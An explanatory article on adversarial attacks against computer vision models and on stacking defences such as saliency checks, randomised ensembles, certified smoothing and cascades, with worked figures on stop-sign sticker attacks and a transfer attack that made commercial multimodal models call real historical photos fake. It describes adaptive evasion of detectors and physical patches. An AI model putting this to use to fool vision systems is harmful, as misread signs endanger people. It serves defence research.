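# Combining several defences against adversarial attacks on computer vision models

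## Adversarial attacks on vision models and the ways defences are combined

Computer vision models make decisions from images, such as which road sign is ahead, whether a face matches a passport, or whether a photograph breaks a platform's rules. An attacker can usually make such a model err, often by changing the image so slightly that a person would still read it correctly. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and making one is an adversarial attack. Two groups independently found an effective method in 2013, according to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Engineers have proposed many defences since, but few have worked well alone. Some designers therefore combine several: checks on what drove the model's answer, estimates of its uncertainty, models trained or built to resist attack, and checks that answers agree from one video frame to the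 next. Whether the combination is stronger than its best single defence depends heavily on who the attacker is and how much they know.

An attacker who can reach a stop sign, but not the car approaching it, might try to make the car's software misread the sign. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres a second. If the sign becomes legible at 40 metres and the camera runs at 30 frames a second, the software has just under three seconds, or about 86 frames, to read it.

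### How an attack works

A classifier f takes an image x and returns a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the model's parameters to push down a loss L, a number that is large when the model gives little weight to the correct label y. An attacker holds the model fixed and changes the image to push the loss up. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition: x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Here D is some measure of distance between images, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Finding one is then an optimisation problem:

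maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

The most common choice of D is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any colour value in the image. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, whenever the changes exceed the permitted limit, moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that PGD gets close to the highest loss that gradients alone can find. The same paper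 used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, in which an inner loop searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most and an outer loop adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image.

A stronger search can make an attack far more effective. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, attacked ConvNeXT-L, a large image classifier with no defence, on ten classes of photograph where it scored 100% on clean images. The one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 89.4%, while PGD, with the same fairly large budget of 0.1, reduced it to 8.4%. Testing with only the one-step attack could therefore have made an undefended model seem robust.

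Random testing can't replace a deliberate search for failures either, because an attacker will look for the rare ones. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

### Patches and stickers

Attacks that slightly change every pixel require the attacker to edit the digital image, which someone at the roadside cannot do. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that changes be small and instead confined them to one region, where the attacker can print anything. They optimised a single patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes they had never photographed. A classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence after they placed the patch beside the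 banana. The natural limit to set on such an attack is the share of the image that the patch can cover.

A physical attack also has to work on images taken by a camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles: distance, angle and lighting vary, the attacker does not control the background, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a very faint change. Their method averages the loss over real and synthetically altered views of the sign, penalises unprintable colours, and restricts the change to a mask shaped like graffiti. In their tests, black and white stickers on a real stop sign produced the label they had chosen, Speed Limit 45, in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

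If that last rate applied to the 86 frames above, the model would get about 73 wrong and 13 right. A check across frames would have to rely on those 13.

Retellings of this result tend to omit that Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers they had built themselves, which received a picture already cropped to the sign. A car on the road must first find the sign in the scene using an object detector, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites tests in which the leading detectors of the time withstood the same stickers. This is partial reassurance at best, because NIST describes ShapeShifter, an attack designed for detectors, which has the harder task of fooling the model in many candidate boxes of different sizes at once.

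### What the attacker knows

A threat model states the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The capability is usually given as a perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the image. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly, to black-box access, where the attacker knows neither and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST calls the many cases in between grey-box.

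Black-box attackers have two main methods. They can query the target model repeatedly to infer which changes help fool it. According to NIST, recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build the adversarial example on their own model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another.

Transfer attacks also work against large commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a basic technique that dates from 2016. They ran plain PGD on freely available CLIP models, which link images to text, and submitted the resulting images to commercial models that they could not inspect. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news", with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Claude Opus 4.6 called the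 events fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%.

So keeping the model secret protects it less than one might hope. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep secret only something that is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying, such as random numbers newly drawn for each input.

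### The four components

An explanation check is meant to catch answers that rest on the wrong part of the image. It uses a saliency map, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the model's output. On an ordinary stop sign, one would expect the octagon and the letters to contribute most, but when a sticker is added, a small patch may contribute nearly everything. SentiNet, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes in its survey of defences, locates suspicious regions like this.

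Uncertainty estimates are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned rather than from noise in the image. One way to measure it is to train several models and compare their predictions. If a sign with adversarial stickers is unlike anything in the training data, the predictions should differ more, and the system can treat as unreliable an answer that a single model would have given with full confidence.

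Robust models are meant to prevent errors on adversarial images. Adversarial training is the best-known method. Another is to use an architecture that limits how much any one region of the image can affect the output. Purification, which has the same aim, cleans the image before classification, often with a generative model.

A temporal check compares a model's outputs across video frames. If the reading of a road sign goes from Stop to Speed Limit 45 and back within a tenth of a second, at least one reading is wrong, because the sign has not changed. The check catches errors that come and go between frames, but not a sticker that causes the same misreading in every frame.

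### Ways of joining them

The simplest way to combine defences is in sequence, cleaning the image before classifying it. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) cleans the image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to try to remove the adversarial noise. The paper notes that an attacker who knows about the cleaning can optimise against the cleaner and classifier together. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is possible even when the cleaner has no usable gradient. Because the cleaner's output nearly equals its input, the attacker can run the real cleaner forwards and treat it as doing nothing when computing gradients. Hiding the gradient, known as gradient masking, therefore makes a defence look robust without making it so. The 2018 paper instead places cleaners at randomly chosen points inside the network,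 so that the attacker cannot know which arrangement will run. Each additional possible position for a cleaner doubles the number of arrangements. This defence assumes that an attack on one arrangement does not easily transfer to the others.

In a cascade, a fast check decides whether a slower one runs. A car that has 33 milliseconds to process each frame might compare labels between frames every time and compute a saliency map only when the labels differ. This saves a lot of computation, but the slower check never runs on attacks that the fast one misses, so the cascade cannot detect more attacks than its first stage does.

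A system can also raise the alarm if any one of its checks flags the frame. An attacker must then get past every check, but false alarms can add up. Four checks that each flag 1% of clean frames can together flag up to 4%. Detection improves less if the checks tend to miss the same attacks.

Majority voting suits defences that each produce a label. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many weak defences, each on images altered by a different transformation, and combines their predictions by a vote or a similar rule. It uses many defences because no set of two or three transformations seemed to work against every kind of attack. A majority vote can still be correct when an image fools a minority of the defences, so voting helps only if the same image does not fool most of them.

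Finally, designers can feed all the scores to a small model trained to separate attacked from clean inputs. The model can learn to rate a frame that is mildly odd in two respects as more suspicious than one that is very odd in only one. But it learns this from the attacks its designers had available, and a new attack may produce a different pattern of scores.

### After the alarm

Abstention means declining to give a prediction and passing the case to a fallback or a person. It works well when there is time to do so. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector, an ensemble of several models, that sends uncertain cases to security analysts. The car cannot consult an analyst within 33 milliseconds. Discarding one frame and waiting for the next does almost no harm, but after two seconds of discarded frames the car has nearly reached the junction.

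The system may instead repair the input, for instance by blanking out the suspicious region and classifying the image again. A bad repair is dangerous because the second classification may be wrong without triggering an alarm. The system may also rely on the last trusted reading or a map of stop signs instead of the current image, or it may slow down.

An attacker may also want to trigger alarms. NIST treats disrupting a service as a separate aim from causing wrong predictions, and a sticker that makes every passing car refuse to read a sign disrupts the service without causing any misreadings. Any score that counts refusals as successful defences will fail to measure this kind of attack.

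### What the measures count

Suppose a designer tests a system on 1,000 clean photographs of signs, then on the same photographs altered by the strongest attack found within the budget. The system refuses any image it flags. It reads 960 of the clean images correctly, misreads 10 and refuses 30. It reads 300 of the attacked images correctly, refuses 450 and misreads 250 without flagging them.

| Measure | What it counts | In this test |
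|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Clean inputs classified correctly | 96% |
| Coverage | Inputs not refused (here, clean ones) | 97% |
| False-alarm rate | Clean inputs flagged | 3% |
| Detection rate | Attacked inputs flagged | 45% |
| Robust accuracy | Attacked inputs still classified correctly | 30% |
| Attack success rate | Attacked inputs misread without an alarm | 25% |

A paper could truthfully report that this system resists 30% or 75% of attacks, depending on how the paper counts refusals. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a rule for counting them. A system is robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and, for every permitted change, either classifies the result correctly or rejects it. Refusing a clean image counts as an error, so a system that refuses everything scores zero. By this rule, this system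 scores at most 75%, and less if some of the 40 clean failures are among the images that survived the attack.

A seventh measure, AUROC, needs the alarm scores themselves. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it requires no alarm threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 18 false alarms a minute, so the car's designer cares only about far stricter thresholds, where a detector with a high AUROC may still catch very few attacks. Carlini and colleagues ask for the whole ROC curve, so that readers can see how much clean accuracy is lost at each threshold.

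They also ask for success rates image by image. If one attack beats the system on 20% of images and a second beats it on a different 20%, a results table that lists the attacks separately will show 80% robustness for each, but the system is only 60% robust against an attacker who tries both. Repeated attempts help the attacker in the same way. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker facing a defence that stops 95% of attempts can still try variants in private until one works, and the owner of a similar car could test stickers in a garage.

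### Static and adaptive tests

In a static attack, the attacker maximises the loss of the undefended model f and then submits the result to the defended system. In an adaptive attack, the target of the optimisation is the whole defended system. One common form is:

maximise L(g(x′), y) − λ·s(x′) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where g is the full pipeline, cleaning included, s is the alarm score, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. This distinction does not line up neatly with the one between white-box and black-box access. An attacker with every parameter of the classifier who has never heard of the saliency check is making a static attack. One who can only send queries, but sends them to the complete system and watches for refusals, is adapting.

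The static score measures how well the defence stops existing adversarial examples that were made to attack something else. The adaptive score helps show whether any image within the perturbation budget gets through. A successful attack proves that such an image exists, but a failure doesn't rule one out, because the attack may have been poor. Carlini and colleagues consider a static evaluation "of very limited utility" and a bare minimum that any defence should pass.

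Real attackers often use crude methods. In the phishing case, researchers went through 4,600 pages that the detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. A good score against crude attacks is therefore of some use to that company. But because the sample contains only pages the detector had marked uncertain, it would miss any attack good enough to be classified with confidence.

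### Why designers turned to layers

Single defences have a poor record. Zhang and colleagues report that one group evaded ten published detection methods in 2017, another circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined from a single 2018 conference, and a third broke all thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 that it tested. All three groups used adaptive attacks. Adversarial training has survived such attacks, but it reduces accuracy on clean images, and its protection does not transfer well to other kinds of attack.

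Security engineers routinely use several barriers in a row in case one fails, an approach they call defence in depth. An intruder who gets past the firewall still needs a password and still leaves traces in a log. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach to platforms that deploy vision models, but it depends on the barriers failing for different reasons. In a vision stack, the classifier, the saliency map and the uncertainty estimate all depend on the same pixels, which the attacker chooses, and the formula above can include every alarm score the designer adds. The temporal check has a somewhat better claim to independence, because the attacker does not control how the car moves. However, Eykholt and colleagues optimised their stickers over many distances and angles, and changes in distance and angle account for most of the difference between frames.

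In an early study, *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations of defences and found that adaptive attackers could still beat all of them. In a checklist published two years later, Carlini and colleagues asked anyone who combines defences to "argue why they combine usefully".

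## What theory says about stacking defences

The simplest argument for stacking defences is that several mediocre checks can together miss very few attacks. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Suppose that half of each check's misses have a common cause, because 5% of attacks use a kind of change that none of the checks can detect. Each check still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the rest. Together, the three checks miss all of the first group and almost none of the rest, for a total of 5.01%. That is fifty times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent. A fourth check of the same kind would barely help, because it would also miss the first 5%. Testing the checks one at a time can't reveal whether they miss the same attacks, since each catches 90% either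 way.

Adding checks increases false alarms even when the probabilities of missing an attack don't multiply. If three checks each independently flag 5% of clean images, and the system refuses any flagged image, it refuses 1 − 0.95³ of clean images, or 14.3%. For the car, that is about four frames a second. To bring the total back to 5%, the designer has to set each check to flag only 1.7% of clean images, which usually means each check catches fewer attacks.

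*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) also gives a hopeful result, for a majority vote among models that do about equally well on the same task. Its theorem assumes that an attack fools each model less than half the time and that the models fail independently. Under these assumptions, an attack that fools each model 10% of the time fools a majority of three models 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9% of the time. A second theorem allows weak correlation. But both theorems assume a fixed rule that assigns a change to each image, and whether the models fail independently depends on that rule. The attacker chooses the rule, and an adaptive attacker will choose one that makes the models fail together.

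### The attacker needs only one image

These percentages are averages over a set of attacks. If the stack misses 0.1% of randomly generated variants, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 3,000 the chance is 95%. Following a gradient usually finds a successful variant much faster. So the miss rate matters less than whether any image within the perturbation budget gets past the whole stack.

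For a given clean image, let E₁ be the set of altered images that the classifier misreads and the first check fails to flag. Define E₂, E₃ and so on in the same way for the other checks. These are the evasion sets, and the attacker needs one image that lies in all of them. Let mᵢ be the distance from the clean image to the nearest member of Eᵢ, and m the distance to the nearest image in the intersection. Any image in the intersection is also in each Eᵢ, so it can't be closer than the nearest member of that set. Therefore

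m ≥ max(m₁, m₂, …, mₖ)

Adding a check never makes an undetected misclassification easier to cause, but theory guarantees only that the stack is at least as hard to beat as its strongest check. Any further gain depends on how much the sets of inputs that evade each check overlap.

A toy case with two pixels shows how much the gain can vary. Suppose the attacker must raise one pixel by 3 to beat the first check and a different pixel by 4 to beat the second. Under the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, beating both requires a change of √(9 + 16) = 5. Under the ℓ∞ distance, it requires only the larger of the two changes, which is 4, the same as for the second check alone. If the second check instead requires the attacker to lower the first pixel by 4, no image can beat both checks, however large a change is allowed.

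Under ℓ∞, checks on different parts of the image added nothing here, even though they seem independent. The large gain came from checks that require contradictory changes to evade, so their evasion sets overlap little or not at all. When adversarial examples transfer between defences, that is evidence that the evasion sets overlap. He and colleagues suggest transfer as one reason why beating their combined defences took little more distortion than beating the best component.

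### What refusing can add

Most stacks protect a classifier by refusing suspicious images. Tramèr proved that, ignoring computing time, refusing altered images is easier than classifying them correctly only by a factor of two in the perturbation budget. The theorem covers any system that outputs a label or a refusal, so a classifier with four added checks counts as one detector. Under the rule given earlier, a detector may refuse altered images but not the clean one. If a detector is robust in this sense at distance ε on some share of images, one can construct a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share.

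The constructed classifier first runs the detector on its input image. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. When the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2, the search always succeeds, because the clean image is within that range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the clean image, and the detector gives no wrong labels within that distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

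The proof works only if the distance is a true metric, which means among other things that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and if the detector accepts and correctly classifies the clean image. The resulting classifier may be far too slow to run, since searching all the images within ε/2 is intractable for a neural network. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector robust at ε, which rejects any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The detector's accuracy on clean images may fall to the original classifier's robust accuracy.

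Tramèr argues that the classifier matters even though nobody can run it, because the construction needs no extra training data, and data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The difficulty is with new images, and no known method overcomes it by using more computation on each one. This evidence is not proof, but if a detector's reported score implies a classifier far better than any that exists, the more likely explanation is that the tests were too weak.

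To apply the argument, a reader adds the detector's false-alarm rate, miss rate and error rate on clean images, then subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy with refusals allowed, which the reader can compare with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the budget. Raghuram and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2021 with rates of 20%, 19% and 5% at an ℓ2 budget of 4, so the claimed accuracy was at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of scored 10% at a budget of 2. The same detector's evaluation on handwritten digits used a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could often have replaced one digit with another.

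Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art. Most had been tested only against static attacks. Certified defences, whose scores are proven, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier on CIFAR-10 had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

A designer can run the same check on a whole stack. A claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% at 4/255, where the best result without extra data was about 79% when Tramèr wrote. Passing the check proves little, since a modest claim can also be false. The theorem also doesn't cover the stickers on the stop sign, because patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they change, which isn't a metric.

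### Picking a classifier at random

A defender can also keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each image, so that the attacker doesn't know which will be used. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) use game theory to argue for this. In their game, the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a change for each image. They prove that without randomness the game has no stable outcome. Once the attacker has found the best attack on one classifier, the defender can do better against that attack by switching to another, which gives the attacker a reason to switch too.

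Their second theorem is that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. To build the mixture, they find the best attack on the fixed classifier, then add the classifier that does best against that attack, using it with a small probability. In a toy example with two classes of points, the attacker could change the predicted class of 8 points. Adversarial training reduced this to 7, and an even mixture reduced it to 6.5 on average. The proof assumes two classes, an attacker who does not randomise, and a small penalty on the attacker for altering images.

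Pinot and colleagues then trained such a mixture on CIFAR-10. It reached 55% accuracy against PGD with a budget of 8/255, adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained model. They noted that the method provides no robustness certificate.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that the adapted attack can fail even against mixtures of linear classifiers, the simplest kind. The attack follows the gradient of the average loss, which is the gradient of an in-between classifier that may not be in the mixture. It can therefore settle on a change that fools neither member even when another change would fool one of them. They rebuilt the defence with a small network and measured 61.1% accuracy under the adapted attack. An attack that takes account of each member separately reduced this to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of the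 single adversarially trained model. When they varied the probability of drawing each model, the mixture did best when it never used the second one.

Pinot and colleagues proved that a better mixture exists. This is compatible with Dbouk and Shanbhag's proof that the standard test could not show whether anyone had found one.

A follow-up states exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. Call a classifier's risk the share of images on which an attacker within the budget can make it err. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, count the images on which the attacker can fool either model but no single change fools both. A mixture beats its better member if and only if the share of such images exceeds the difference between the two risks. The best mixture is then always an even one, with risk

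½ × (risk of first + risk of second − share of such images)

If both models have a risk of 50% and their evasion sets don't overlap on 20% of images, the mixture's risk is 40%. If the second model's risk is 75% instead, the 25-point gap between the models exceeds that share, and the defender should use the first model alone. As in the intersection argument, the mixture helps on images where the two evasion sets don't overlap.

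The paper also shows that the risk of a two-model mixture can't fall below the better model's risk or half the worse model's risk, whichever is smaller. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the risk of the second model in the 2020 recipe at 100%, and half of that is 50%. The first model's risk was at least 58%, so no mixture of the two could have been right more than half the time under the best attack. A designer could have used this bound to rule out the reported 55% accuracy without writing a new attack.

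Mixtures trained with the condition in mind do somewhat better than single models. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of four mid-sized networks reached 52.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for a single network, using the same amount of computation. The mixture's measured risk was 48%, well above the theoretical minimum of 13% for four networks that each have the single model's risk of about 51%. Dbouk and Shanbhag identify the transfer of attacks between networks as the obstacle.

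Low transfer between models isn't enough to make a mixture robust either. In the 2022 experiments, three networks trained to have different weaknesses each correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, so their evasion sets looked nearly disjoint. But when the attack targeted all three together, the mixture's accuracy fell to 14.9%. It would have stayed near two thirds if no change could fool more than one network at a time. The attacks on single models had missed the overlap because they weren't designed to search for it.

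*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reaches a similar condition outside vision, for people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision. Good components are accurate, and people can game either one but not both at once. It is less clear whether the randomness itself helps. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a classifier can use a fixed list of noise draws instead of adding fresh noise to each input, and lose little robustness if the list is long enough.

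### Certificates from noise

Noise can also give a certificate. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image barely moves this cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't shift by much. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard formula for the ℓ2 distance within which the winning label can't change:

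r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and p₂ is an upper bound on any other label's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If colour values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, p₁ is 90% and p₂ is 10%, then r is 0.64. In practice, the system estimates the shares from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability.

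Unlike every test score so far, the proof holds however the attacker searches. But the radius is small. Dividing it by the square root of the number of colour values converts it to an ℓ∞ budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a radius of 0.64 becomes about 3/255. For a 224 × 224 photograph it becomes 0.4/255, less than one step on the usual colour scale. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that this dependence on image size holds for a large family of noise distributions.

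Stronger noise would enlarge the radius if the classifier could still recognise the noisy copies, but it often can't. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) shows in theory that, for nonlinear classifiers, enough noise to smooth away the pockets of adversarial examples also introduces a lot of error. The paper tries to combine smoothing with a form of adversarial training that is backed by a proof.

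Lyu and colleagues prove a more directly useful result for stacks, covering defences that work in several steps. Each step receives the image only with its own noise added, and later steps may depend on the results of earlier ones. The whole procedure has the same certificate as a single step with noise σ, where 1/σ² is the sum of 1/σᵢ² over the steps and σᵢ is the noise level of step i. For a combined σ of 0.5, two equally noisy steps need noise of about 0.71 each. Their system uses the first noisy copy of the image to decide which parts matter, then masks the rest before the second step. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points.

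### Joining certified and uncertified parts

Most stacks will include defences without certificates, and where these are placed determines how much of the certified guarantee still holds. If an uncertified detector runs after a certified classifier, the system can only return the classifier's original answer or refuse when the perturbation is within the certified radius. An attacker limited to that radius still can't make the system misclassify an image that the classifier labels correctly when clean, but may be able to make it refuse.

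An uncertified cleaner in front of the classifier is worse, because the certificate then covers only small changes to the cleaned image. A tiny change to the original might make the cleaner produce something very different. Adding the noise before the cleaner solves this, because Lyu and colleagues' proof covers any processing of the noisy image.

Routing inputs between models can break the guarantee even when every model's certificate is valid. In a cascade of certified models, the first model that can certify its own answer decides the output. Suppose the first model can't certify any answer for a clean stop sign, but the second certifies Stop, so the cascade reports Stop as certified. If an attacker alters the sign slightly, the first model may certify Speed Limit 45, and the cascade will report that instead. Both models' certificates are still valid, but the attacker has changed which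 model decides the output.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that this can happen and demonstrate it in practice. One published cascade for handwritten digits had a reported certified accuracy of 96.3%, but their attack cut its accuracy to 11.2%. The best single model in the cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%, so it would have been much more robust on its own.

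Voting can preserve the guarantee if the system treats every model without a certificate as a vote the attacker controls, as Mangal and colleagues do. The ensemble gets a certificate only if the certified votes for the winner outnumber the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. In their thought experiment, three models each have certified, correct answers on 50 of 100 images, arranged so that exactly two of them cover each of the first 75. The vote then certifies 75 images. If each model covered a separate third instead, the vote would certify none. The models therefore need to certify different but overlapping sets of images, which Mangal and colleagues found hard to achieve on realistic data.

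*Robust and Accurate* (2022) uses a selector that sends each image either to a certified network or to a more accurate uncertified one. The selector needs a certificate too, or an attacker could reroute the image. In one set of results, accuracy on clean images was 83.4% with no certificates and 75.8% when the average certified radius was 0.65.

### From certificates to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates do not yet make deployed models secure. A certificate shows that the model gives nearby images the same label, not that the label is correct. An adversarial example can also have a certificate if it is far enough inside the wrong label's region, and a model that gives every image the same label can certify all of them. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use published certificates to guide their search, and that a "guarantee"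 may persuade users to drop other protections.

Cullen and colleagues consider the obvious reply that partial protection is better than none. A more exact reply applies when every attacker is limited to a budget ε and the system accepts an image only if its certified radius exceeds ε. The clean original must then lie inside that radius, so the attack cannot have changed the label. An adversarial example can pass only if the attacker moved the image farther than its certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant under such a limit, although it may have been wrong before the attack.

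So the disagreement is mostly about whether real attackers keep to the budget. A sticker that covers a tenth of a CIFAR-10-sized image and changes each colour value there by half the scale has an ℓ2 size of about 8.8, nearly fourteen times the radius of 0.64 calculated above. A small rotation of the sign can also be a large change in ℓ2. Some architectures certify against patches directly, but on a different principle from adding noise.

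## Tests of explanation methods as a check for attacks

Researchers have used saliency maps to train attack detectors, find and cover adversarial patches, and train models to rely on relevant parts of the image. These methods work much better against patches than against faint changes spread over the whole image.

### How to compute a saliency map

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the predicted label's score. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score would change if the pixel were slightly brighter. An attacker running PGD computes almost the same quantity, with the loss in place of the score. But a gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. If a sticker has already pushed the probability of Speed Limit 45 to 99.9%, brightening the sticker slightly barely changes that probability, so the map may be faint there.

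Grad-CAM works with larger regions. The inner layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly some learned pattern, such as a curved edge, appears at each position. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, set out the calculation. They take the gradient of the label's probability with respect to every cell of every feature map, then average it over each map to get one weight per map. They multiply each feature map F by its weight α, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero:

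map = max(0, α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + … + αₙFₙ)

Finally, they stretch the grid to the size of the image. The result is coarse because YOLO, the object detector they used, divides an image into only 19 × 19 blocks.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the score for Speed Limit 45 is 0 with the whole sign hidden, 0.5 with only the sticker visible, 0.1 with only the rest of the sign visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing the sticker first adds 0.5, and revealing it second adds 0.8, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.65. The rest of the sign gets 0.25. The two values add up to the full score of 0.9. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses this property to describe the whole family of methods that SHAP belongs to. An image with n regions has 2ⁿ combinations,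 so practical versions of SHAP approximate the average.

### Training a detector on the maps

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a neural network to recognise attacks from SHAP values, which they used to measure the contributions of neurons in the last layer before the output rather than of pixels. They expected attacks to alter fragile features but not robust ones, so that an image of a car altered to make the model see a cat would show a mixture of car and cat features. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had 64 neurons in that layer and ten possible labels, so each image had a signature of 640 numbers.

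The detector was trained on about 19,500 normal signatures and 10,100 attacked ones. On new images it reached an AUROC of 0.966, and a second detector for handwritten digits reached 0.967. Leaving one type of attack out of the training data and testing on it gave almost the same scores, so the detectors seem to have learned something these attacks have in common.

But the attacks were all static. Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, noting that the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable. An attacker can work around this with a differentiable approximation, as with the image cleaners described earlier. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, only one linear layer and the conversion to probabilities come after these neurons, so each SHAP value is roughly the difference between the neuron's activation and its average, multiplied by a fixed weight. This similarity also makes it unclear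 how much the explanation contributed, because the experiments don't include a detector trained on the raw activations.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026), a preprint, tested NoiseCAM on German traffic signs, which is closer to the car's problem. NoiseCAM compares two relatives of Grad-CAM, one that gives each feature map a single weight and one that weights every position separately, and treats the discrepancy between them as a sign of tampering. According to the abstract, it identified about 53% of attacked inputs, which is only slightly better than chance. The alarm threshold was the median score of images with random noise added, so half of those images exceed it by design, and an uninformative score would flag about half of all inputs.

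The detailed results are worse than the abstract suggests. The 53% matches the accuracy over attacked and unattacked images together, while the detection rate was 45% for the faintest attack and 32% for the strongest. The reported precision implies that half the test images were attacked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. It also implies that NoiseCAM flagged about 42% and 26% of the unattacked images in those two tests. NoiseCAM's AUROC was 0.52 to 0.53, compared with 0.78 to 0.83 when the classifier's own confidence was used as the alarm score, though that score produced many false alarms. The one-step attack is easier to detect from confidence because it isn't designed to make the model confident in its wrong answer, but NoiseCAM was tested on the same attack.

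NoiseCAM may have failed because the attack changed the label without changing the region that the model relied on. In the attacked examples that the preprint shows, the map stayed on the sign and became only a little fainter and more diffuse. NoiseCAM may do better on large photographs, since this test used 32 × 32 pixel images and a small classifier. Its performance also varied by sign. Under the strongest attack, its AUROC was above 0.7 for "no passing" but around 0.35 or lower for "road work".

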